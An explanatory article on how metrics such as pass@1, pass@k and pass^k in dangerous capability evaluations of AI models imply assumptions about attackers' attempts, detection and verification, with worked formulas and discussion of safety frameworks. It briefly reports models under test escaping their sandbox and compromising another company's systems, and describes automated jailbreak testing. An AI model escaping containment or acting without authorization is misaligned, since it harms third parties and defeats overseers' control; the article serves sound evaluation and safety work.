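# Metrics in Dangerous Capability Evaluations and the Threat Models They Assume

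## What these evaluations measure and what a threat model contains

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Evaluators cannot let the harm happen, so they use stand-ins such as exam questions about laboratory work or copies of vulnerable software on isolated machines. The result is usually a number, and someone then has to decide what it means outside the test.

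AI developers test their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also test them. Developers bring in outside evaluators too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber ability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports their findings alongside OpenAI's own. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results. Decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards depend on these results. In 2026, decisions about whether training could continue began to depend on them too.

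CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. A model can be very good at something without being dangerous in this sense. For example, a propagandist with a model that writes propaganda in bulk still has to find an audience.

### The main kinds of test

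Question sets are the quickest evaluations to run. The evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions and reports the percentage it gets right, which means little without a human score for comparison. One set that OpenAI used has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question describes a laboratory scenario and offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. On another set, 108 open-ended questions about errors in published lab protocols, Astra scored 41.36% against an expert line of 54%. How refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses the line. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, where the line was 80%, Astra scored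 63.33%, but 90% once OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer.

Agent tasks come closer than question-answering tests to measuring whether a model can do a job. The model works through software that lets it run commands, read the output and try again inside a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from other systems. This isolation can fail: in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had found a way out and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Each task ends with a result that a program can check. In ExploitGym, a collection of 869 challenges built on known software flaws, the model has to break into a target and bring back a secret string, and a second AI system confirms that it used the intended flaw. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, while ExploitBench, a similar test, gives credit for up to 16 stages on the way to full control.

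Evaluations of agents usually report the share of tasks solved. An agent may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, so this share depends on how many runs the evaluator allows. Evaluators write pass@1 for the probability that a single attempt succeeds and pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

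Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, link many such tasks in sequence. The model starts with a foothold or no access and must reach a goal, and the evaluator counts completed runs or steps reached. Models can score much lower on a full range than on single tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an earlier OpenAI model had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks but completed a 32-step corporate network in only 2 of 10 attempts. That gap has since narrowed. The network in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 runs. The Institute had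 switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

Expert red-teaming produces fewer numbers. Specialists probe the model as an attacker might, or set it to work on a realistic target, and then write a judgement. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser without hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. Such a result proves that the model can complete the task, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. Experts can also discount a score. One Astra answer earned full credit on a SecureBio biology test, but SecureBio's reviewers then raised efficiency and reliability problems that left the answer's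 practical use uncertain.

The last kind is a controlled trial in which one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. Evaluators call the difference or ratio between the groups' results uplift. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, a 10% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 34% in the model group, not 47%. That task was written, but in a second trial 153 people did the physical laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many completed it.

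Evaluators choose among these tests according to what they need to show. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three common strategies. The first, which requires the fewest resources, is to compare a new model with an older one already judged safe. Question sets are often enough for this. The second is to test one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as laboratory technique for a novice. The third and most direct is to simulate a large part of the attack from end to end, with and without the model. This requires no assumption about where the bottleneck lies, but it takes much more time and many more people.

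### From a test result to a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023. California now requires large developers to publish one, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company frameworks laid a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

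Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company links tests to safeguards. Google identifies the main ways it can foresee a model leading to severe harm and, for each, sets a threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need. Staff then run "early warning evaluations", with an alert line that should trip if the model might reach the threshold before its next full assessment. When it trips, internal and outside experts judge how close the model is to the threshold and draw up a response. This usually means protecting the model's weights (the trained numbers, which a thief could run without safeguards) and restricting what users can get out of the released model. A review of the remaining risk comes before any release. The experts may also conclude that the model is still far from the threshold and reset the alert line.

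OpenAI's handling of Astra is one example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which also requires them during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls. Many of those workloads were still on hold on August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also promised a revision of the framework. By September 1, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the resulting release delay, new monitoring, and initial restriction of advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

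No single score was decisive in these assessments. OpenAI calls its warning lines "indicative". In biology, Astra crossed three of the four lines that bear on the High level, two of them on tests that OpenAI suspects have become too easy to be informative, and the company treated the model as High as a precaution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic therefore publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that sets test results beside threat models and safeguards, in addition to the system card for each model.

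### The six parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what skills, resources and number of attempts, against what defences, and with what result. It can be broken into six parts.

1. The actor's skill. Anthropic wrote one of its thresholds around people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another around expert teams.
2. Their money and computing power. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top international programmes. Money can also buy longer runs of the model.
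3. How many attempts they get. Some attackers can fail all day at no cost. Others give themselves away with the first mistake.
4. Whether they can tell that an attempt worked. An attacker who can check results may throw away ninety-nine bad answers and use the hundredth. One who cannot check has to pick an answer and trust it.
5. What they could do without the model. CSIS pictures a ladder on which every actor already stands at some height, thanks to the expertise, equipment and contacts they have. The model adds rungs, and the evaluator wants to know how much closer those rungs bring this actor to the harm.
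6. The harm at stake. Google separates "severe" from "significant" harm and sets a lower threshold for the second. For its expert-team threshold, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

Defences are not listed separately because they act through the other parts. Good monitoring, for instance, reduces the number of attempts, and a network that reveals nothing makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether an attempt worked. The third and fourth parts, attempts and feedback, are the easiest to forget. CSIS's checklist for evaluators covers the actor, the bottleneck, the outcome and the remaining barriers, but not attempts or feedback.

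Automated AI research fits this scheme less well. The actor may be the developer, using its own model to build the next one faster, and the company can learn as much from watching its own progress as from a test. Google allows for this when judging its research thresholds. The actor may even be the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planned its safeguards for Astra around both a malicious user and a model acting without authorization.

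### Two example attackers

The two attackers below are hypothetical. One is a criminal who scans thousands of small firms for weaknesses and extorts money from the ones he breaks into. The other is a state team ordered to break into one well-guarded target, such as the control network of a power company.

| Part of the threat model | Criminal scanning small firms | State team with one target |
|---|---|---|
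| Skill | Can run tools that others wrote; rarely finds a new flaw | Specialists who find new flaws for a living |
| Money and computing power | A few thousand dollars and a rented model | Millions of dollars and its own hardware |
| Attempts | Thousands; a failure costs almost nothing | One or a few; detection may close the way in for good |
| Can they tell it worked? | Yes, within minutes | Only partly; the access may be a decoy or may not last |
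| Without the model | Already catches the worst-protected firms | Could probably succeed anyway, with more people and more months |
| Harm at stake | Modest for each victim, large in total | One event, possibly a blackout across a region |

The table leaves out rehearsal. The state team may get only one try at the real network, but it can build a copy and practise on that as often as it likes. It can check its work this way only to the extent that the copy resembles the real network. The criminal has no reason to rehearse, because after a failed attempt he can attack another firm instead.

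The criminal and the state team also care about different targets, and evaluators sometimes report results in a way that separates these targets. Irregular's FrontierCyber test sets challenges on real software and hardware and sorts them by difficulty. Irregular found that success on the Easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, to 63% with Astra. That is a large change for the criminal if small firms run software that is about as easy to break. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is only weak evidence that Astra couldn't help the state team, because OpenAI's own experts watched it break a hardened browser. They had let it run for more than a day with up to 64 helper agents, and a state can pay for that kind of effort.

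## The argument that a metric carries a threat model

An evaluator who has run a test a hundred times can report the average success rate, the best run, or whether any run succeeded at all. There is an argument that this choice does the work of a threat model whenever nobody has written one down. It has four premises:

1. A decision to release a model needs a claim about risk.
2. A test score supports a claim about risk only together with assumptions about the attacker.
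3. Each metric fixes some of those assumptions.
4. Reports often leave the assumptions unsaid.

If all four hold, anyone who treats the score as evidence about risk must fill in the missing assumptions, and by default they come from the metric.

Few people would dispute the first premise, since the safety side of a release decision is about how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

The second premise needs more support. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the damage. A capability test covers the hazard and part of the frequency. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an attack. Three leading models of the time refused at most 10% of the questions and answered between 33% and 55% correctly.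 Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up known techniques, saved attackers little money and was of little use to a complete novice. That rating is their own judgement, and the models are long out of date, but the example shows that a model can get a worrying score and still pose only a moderate risk.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, spell out what has to be added to a score. In simplified form, they estimate the yearly harm from one type of cyberattack as

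harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A test score is most directly relevant to the third factor. Even for that factor, Murray and colleagues needed experts to judge what a given benchmark score would mean for a real attack.

### A safe that opens once in a hundred tries

A safe illustrates the third premise. Suppose each try takes ten seconds and has a 1% chance of opening the door, whatever happened on earlier tries. A burglar who has the building to himself all night can make 360 tries in the first hour, which gives him a 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰ chance of getting in by then, about 97%. A thief who has ten seconds before the guard comes back gets one try, so his chance is 1%.

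Suppose a testing laboratory has to publish one figure for this safe. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Both are correct. A shopkeeper who reads 1% will probably feel secure, and he is right to if thieves only have time for one try. If he reads 63%, he may buy a better safe, which is a waste of money if a guard walks past every ten seconds. Either way, he has assumed something about the burglar, probably without noticing. The burglar's 97% also holds only if he can see the door open and a failed try doesn't set off an alarm.

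Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an AI model that succeeds at 5% of its tasks may or may not be dangerous, depending on the threat model.

### Three meanings of "encodes"

The claim that a metric encodes a threat model could mean that the metric entails it, that the metric suits it, or that the evaluator chose the metric because of it.

Entailment is the strictest of these, and a metric alone entails nothing about attackers. The safe's pass@100 is 63% even if nobody ever tries to rob it. But treating 63% as a burglar's chance of success entails that he gets a hundred tries, recognises a success when he has one, and needs only one. These conditions follow from the definition of pass@100, whatever the laboratory intended.

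Suiting a threat model is a looser relation. A metric suits a threat model if it helps someone judge that attacker, and one metric can suit several threat models. The safe's pass@1 is the thief's chance of success, but it also helps in judging the burglar, because anyone who knows how many tries the burglar gets can work out his chance from it. Evaluators sometimes publish two metrics for one test so that readers can choose. Gekker and colleagues describe Cybench, a set of hacking exercises with one score for finishing a whole task unaided and another for the average share of sub-tasks completed. They think the whole-task score fits the risk from a model acting alone, and the sub-task score fits the risk from a model that helps a human attacker with particular steps.

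Readers cannot tell from a number alone why the evaluator chose the metric. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives two reasons for paying attention to a model's maximum score. One dangerous answer may be enough to cause serious harm, and the best run may also be an early sign of what the model could do with better supporting software. The first reason concerns an attacker and the second concerns future versions of the system, but an evaluator with either reason would publish the same figure. Pass@100 could likewise describe one attacker with a hundred tries or a hundred attackers with one try each, if the question is whether anyone succeeds. Catching attackers after their first failure would stop the single attacker but would make no difference to the hundred. Some evaluators presumably report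 pass@1 because extra runs cost money.

A reader can therefore work out which assumptions about an attacker must hold for the number to be the attacker's chance of success, but the evaluator has to say whether they believed any of those assumptions.

### How much reports leave unstated

STREAM has 28 criteria, which its developers revised after feedback from 23 outside experts. It asks a report to name the type of actor, the route to misuse and the AI capabilities that would help. It also asks evaluators to justify their choice of summary statistic, and one of its invented examples shows why. A fictional model averages 47.3% over five runs. With better supporting software, higher resource limits and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. In another invented passage, human experts average 62%. If both passages described the same test, the model would be well below the experts on one result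 and slightly above them on the other. (Only part of that gap comes from taking the best of five, since the software and the limits changed too.)

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met, fully or partly, by at least one report, and the other seven by none. All three reports lacked example questions, a full account of how the evaluators had drawn out the model's abilities, and concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

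They also found a case where the choice of scoring changed the result. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology.

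These reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their count also measures the fourth premise only indirectly, because STREAM has no criterion for how many tries the attacker gets or whether he can recognise a success. A report could meet every criterion and leave out both.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risk. Results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. One of GovAI's nine recommendations is a standard format for reporting uplift. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) adds that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing,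 and that nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions.

Some of these omissions are deliberate. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that companies share fully specified biological threat models within trusted networks, not publicly. That is a good reason to withhold the steps of an attack, but a much weaker one to withhold the number of tries a test assumes, from which an attacker would learn very little.

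### Evaluators who start from the threat model

Some practitioners build their tests in the opposite order. Gekker and colleagues, who worked at the testing company Pattern Labs, begin with the decision that the test should inform. They pick the threat models that bear on that decision, derive the critical capabilities from those, and set a threshold last. In their worked example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about insiders, so the example excludes the ability to research a target from outside. The remaining critical capabilities are spreading through the internal network and doing damage, and the threshold is a 10% success rate.

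The 10% threshold is only a working assumption, but it shows how much an attacker's chance of success depends on the number of tries. At that threshold, an insider whose first failure gets him caught has a 10% chance of succeeding, while one who can make 20 independent tries has an 88% chance. Gekker and colleagues mention that evaluators can limit attempts to imitate an attacker's real constraints, but they leave the number of runs out of their advice on designing a test and assign it to the wider risk assessment.

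*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) writes the argument out more fully. A safety case, already used in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into risk models, each made up of an actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In one, a person with some technical background but little knowledge of security uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks to represent that risk and has to argue separately that the tasks are adequate, that the passing score is adequate, and that the evaluators tried hard enough. Goemans and colleagues also list ways each step could fail, such as commercial pressure leading evaluators to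 pick tasks that the model does badly on.

They describe the template as an attempt to state explicitly an argument already implicit in developers' evaluations, which supports the fourth premise. They give their actors budgets and deadlines, from up to $1,000 and several weeks for the non-expert to up to $1 billion and several years for the best-resourced states. A reader could estimate a number of tries from these figures, though the definitions don't limit how many times an attacker can fail.

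### Objections

For some purposes, an evaluator can treat a metric as only a measurement and leave its use to others. Comparing pass@1 across successive models, for example, shows whether they are improving without requiring anyone to imagine an attacker. Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider a similar case for measuring without a threat model, which is that tracking capabilities broadly gives early warning because nobody can reliably predict which ones will become dangerous. But Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that even a claim about capability is an inference that presupposes a theory of what being capable at a task means. One evaluator may count a task as within a model's ability if the model succeeds once in ten runs, while another requires success every time. A metric also stops being only a measurement once a developer uses it to justify a release. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask researchers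 either to assess the risk properly or to state that their findings cover technical ability only. A developer can't take the second option in the part of a system card that explains why a model is safe to release.

Safety frameworks do state threat models. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum finds that they converge on one threshold, meaningful help to people with little skill. This weakens the fourth premise but doesn't refute it, because these descriptions mostly cover who the attacker is. STREAM's model answer is unusually specific, describing a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, but even it gives no number of attempts. STREAM does ask evaluators to disclose best-of-several sampling and resource limits, but only as facts about the test, so readers have to judge whether those match a realistic attacker. The frameworks are also vague in other respects.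 *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores their overall risk management from 8% to 34%, and finds that company decisions are hard to predict from their commitments.

A developer could try to avoid choosing an attacker by testing the worst case, with safeguards off, many attempts, the best tools available and perhaps extra training to make the model as harmful as possible. If the model still fails, it should also fail for weaker attackers, as long as the tasks resemble real attacks. High scores are harder to interpret. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand, but that result doesn't show that an attacker with one attempt has only a 1% chance. Evaluators also can't reach the true worst case. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may be able to train a model on private collections of software flaws that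 evaluators lack. They suggest cautious thresholds to make up for this, but how cautious these should be depends on which attackers the developer wants to cover, so the developer still has to choose.

The best reply to the argument is that no sensible company relies on one number. Experts look at many results together, and Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons for working this way. Several metrics can correct one another. A reader who has both the 1% and the 63% for the safe is less likely to be misled. But the tests can also share a weakness. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that low scores on existing biology benchmarks are reassuring while high scores are highly ambiguous. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not remove that ambiguity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence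 Regulation* (2026) warns that averaging evidence into a single risk score can hide a serious weakness in one part of the evidence.

Expert judgement also depends on a threat model that isn't written down, so the experts may be picturing different attackers. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each factor in one attack scenario. The experts' estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage varied far more than their estimates for the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attempts has no upper limit. Even so, the experts disagreed most about quantities that a test score does not measure.

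## How many attempts the attacker gets

One of those quantities is the number of attempts each attacker can make, and three common metrics treat it differently. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on any one attempt, and a failure makes the next attempt neither easier nor harder. Then:

- pass@1 is p.
- pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, because the only way to miss is to fail k times in a row.
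- pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is pᵏ.

A model that succeeds half the time has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Evaluators don't know p. They run the model n times on a task, count c successes, and estimate from there. The usual method comes from research on models that write code. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on testing such models, traces pass@k to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. In the original version, the evaluator generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed every test. The result depended heavily on luck. OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, introduced a steadier estimate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the evaluator generates n programs, at least as many as k, and calculates how often a random batch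 of k drawn from them would contain a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible batches that contain only failures. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator computes this for each task and averages the results.

For example, The Decoder reports that in a recent cyber evaluation, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten, and 35 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 35/120, or 71%.

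Putting the observed 30% straight into 1 − (1 − p)³ gives 66%, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* finds that this shortcut consistently gives too low an estimate. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

The Codex estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be far off. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and so with a pass@3 from 19% to 96%. For k = 8 the formula gives 100%, because only seven runs failed and any eight must include a success.

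The formula also can't estimate pass@k when k is larger than n, so an evaluator with 30 runs can estimate pass@30 but not pass@1,000. Some attackers do have a thousand tries. If a model solves a task once in 200 attempts on average, 30 runs would show no success 86% of the time, yet an attacker with a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed.

### Three attackers with the same model

Suppose a model gives an attacker a 2% chance of success per attempt. With fifty independent attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

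Now take an attacker who may try as often as he likes until the defenders catch him. Each failure gives him away with probability d, here 10%. Call his chance of succeeding before they catch him S. Either he succeeds at once, with probability p, or he fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and is back where he started. So

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

which rearranges to

S = p / (p + d − pd)

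With p = 0.02 and d = 0.1, the attacker's chance of succeeding before he is caught is 0.02/0.118, or about 17%. He has no fixed limit on attempts, but on average he makes only eight or nine before he succeeds or gets caught. If the defenders noticed only 1% of failures, his chance would be 67%, slightly better than with fifty attempts and no risk of detection. If they noticed every failure, it would fall to 2%, the same as pass@1.

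The same four situations look quite different as models improve:

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in fifty | Success before capture, with 10% risk per failure | Five successes out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 17% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 99.5% | 53% | 0.001% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 91% | 3% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99% | 59% |

Raising an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 10% to 90% matters a great deal if they have only one attempt or need five successes in a row. It makes almost no difference if they need one success and can try fifty times without penalty, because they would almost certainly have succeeded at 10%.

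A model can also change d by helping the attacker stay hidden. On short challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, Irregular found an average success rate of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion challenges, the two models were almost level, at 52% and 51%. If the same held on real networks, switching from Sol to Astra would raise an attacker's chance of success per attempt but hardly reduce the risk of getting caught. It may well not hold, since these are averages over a fixed set of exercises.

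The formula also simplifies by treating p and d as constant. Defenders who notice something odd may watch more closely, so each failure makes the next attempt riskier for the attacker.

### Why an average can't be converted

Benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks, and applying the formula above to that average overstates pass@k when success rates vary across tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a set have a 4% success rate and the other half have a 0% success rate. The average is 2%, and the formula gives a pass@50 of 64%. But the model will solve about 87% of the first half within fifty attempts and none of the second, so the true average pass@50 is about 44%.

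Any variation in difficulty between tasks makes the shortcut's estimate too high across the set, because of the same flattening curve that makes it too low on a single task.

*GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on the model's release, gives results from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had the same 55.9% chance, four attempts would have solved 96%. The figures look more like those of a model that solves 69% of the tasks about four times in five and can't do the rest. Retrying mainly helped on tasks the model could do but had failed by chance. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so most of its first-attempt failures were on tasks it could do.

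The converted figure is sometimes right, however. In the example with two kinds of task, 64% is the correct chance of success for an attacker who makes one attempt at each of fifty randomly chosen targets. The chance is 44% for an attacker who picks one target at random and tries it fifty times. So the criminal scanning small firms can do better than the state team with the same model and the same number of attempts, because he can move on from an impossible target. Even 44% is misleading for the state team, since its chance against its one target is either 87% or zero.

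Evaluators could settle most of this by publishing the number of runs and successes for every task. A reader could then estimate pass@k for the whole set without assuming that all tasks are equally hard.

### What has to be true of the attacker

Pass@k suited the programmers who first used it because another attempt takes seconds, a failed program does no damage, and running the tests shows which program works. Anyone who reads pass@k as an attacker's chance of success assumes that the attack is similar in all three ways.

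When retries are expensive, the expected cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded) is more useful than pass@k. It also isn't obvious what counts as one attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes ExploitBench runs of up to 300 turns. In one mode, the test software urged the model to continue if it stopped early without full success, which raised Mythos 5.1's average from 11.80 to 12.61 of the 16 stages. Within one such run, a model can try something, see it fail, and try something else. The evaluator counts this as a single attempt, but on a live network each failure might have set off an alarm, so even pass@1 can overstate the chances of an attacker who is allowed only one mistake.

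A failed attempt also has to leave the target unchanged. Evaluators ensure this by giving each run a fresh copy of the environment, but real defenders may respond to a failed attempt by patching the flaw or closing the account the attacker was using. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 notes that real systems update quickly and "resist repeated intrusion attempts". An attacker can only partly avoid this problem by rehearsing on a copy of the target.

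Finally, the attacker has to recognise success, since extra attempts are no use to someone who can't check his answers. Most attackers will have some imperfect way of checking. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the attacker acts on the first answer that passes. With a 2% success rate per answer, his chance of acting on a correct one is 0.02/0.118, or about 17%. This is the detection formula with the false-acceptance rate in place of d, because a wrong answer that passes the check ends his search, as capture would.

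#### Software and laboratory work

Software exploits come closest to meeting these conditions. An attacker who tries to take control of a program usually knows within seconds whether the attempt worked. Anthropic considers moderate success rates on web application flaws concerning because attackers can test locally and lose little when an attempt fails.

Laboratory work allows far fewer attempts than attacks on software. Anthropic describes the biological processes it worries about as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure, often with one or more bottleneck steps. It may take days or weeks to see whether an experiment worked, and a failed one may not show which step went wrong. Suppose each round takes three weeks and has a 2% chance of success. An attacker could complete 17 rounds in a year, with a 29% chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt at a software exploit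 took an hour, 17 attempts would take less than a day.

A model can write fifty laboratory protocols in an afternoon, but the attacker still has to choose between them, and how well he chooses depends on what he already knows. Experts who probed Opus 4.6 told Anthropic that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. So a best-of-many score on written protocols is more relevant to an expert team than to a novice, even if both can generate the same number of answers.

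Pass@k could also understate the danger, because it treats each attempt as a fresh start. A person can learn from his failures, especially with help from a model that is good at troubleshooting, so his tenth experiment may have a much better chance of working than his first. He may also be able to check intermediate steps or run several experiments at once, which independent runs on a benchmark don't capture.

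### When every attempt has to succeed

Pass^k fits operations that fail if any one attempt fails. Suppose the state team must disable three sites at the same moment, and a failure at any one would alert the others. With a 90% chance of success at each site, the team has a 73% chance of disabling all three.

At high success rates, this metric separates models that look similar on pass@1. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to build working exploits from known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic ran five trials on each of 50 categories of crash. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 98.0% of the trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. If every trial had those chances, Mythos 5.1 would succeed ten times in a row 82% of the time and Mythos 5 only 29% of the time. (Those figures are probably too low for a typical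 category. If the failures cluster in a few hard ones, the model is more reliable on the rest than its average suggests.)

Showing that a model is reliable takes many runs. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the AI Security Institute's hardest network in all 12 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. With only five attempts, that model would have a perfect record 29% of the time.

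Defenders face the same arithmetic, because a safeguard has to hold every time. In one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI lets an automated attacker adjust its approach over several turns. When the attacker gets n attacks, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is the defender's pass^n, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@n. A safeguard that holds against 99% of attacks would survive fifty independent attacks only 61% of the time.

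In a similar test, Anthropic limits its automated attacker to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker is told when the safeguards have blocked it and can rewind the conversation to try another route. This setup reasonably represents someone who can keep opening new accounts, but it is too pessimistic if the developer bans people after a few blocked requests and they can't easily come back. The detection formula is a better guide in that case.

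### What developers report

Anthropic changed how it reports cybersecurity evaluations during 2026. For Opus 4.6, released in February, it reported pass@30. On the Cybench hacking exercises, it also reported an average pass@1 of 93%, compared with 100% with 30 trials.

Anthropic didn't give a general reason for choosing 30 attempts, but some of its comments on particular challenges bear on the choice. A failed web attack sets the attacker back little, which is an argument for allowing many attempts. Anthropic was more doubtful about challenges that simulate a whole network. It wrote that a high pass@N might not directly help novices, who need the model to do everything by itself, but that the model's ability to explore and test hypotheses could still help experts.

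For attacks on software running on a remote server, Anthropic wrote that consistent success is probably a minimum requirement for meaningful help. But it reported pass@30, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. Opus 4.6 solved five of the seven challenges in this category at least once, which doesn't show that it could solve any of them consistently. Pass@30 makes more sense as a way to rule that ability out, because a model that fails all 30 attempts at a challenge can't solve it consistently. Such a model might still have a success rate of several per cent, which would be plenty for an attacker who can retry freely.

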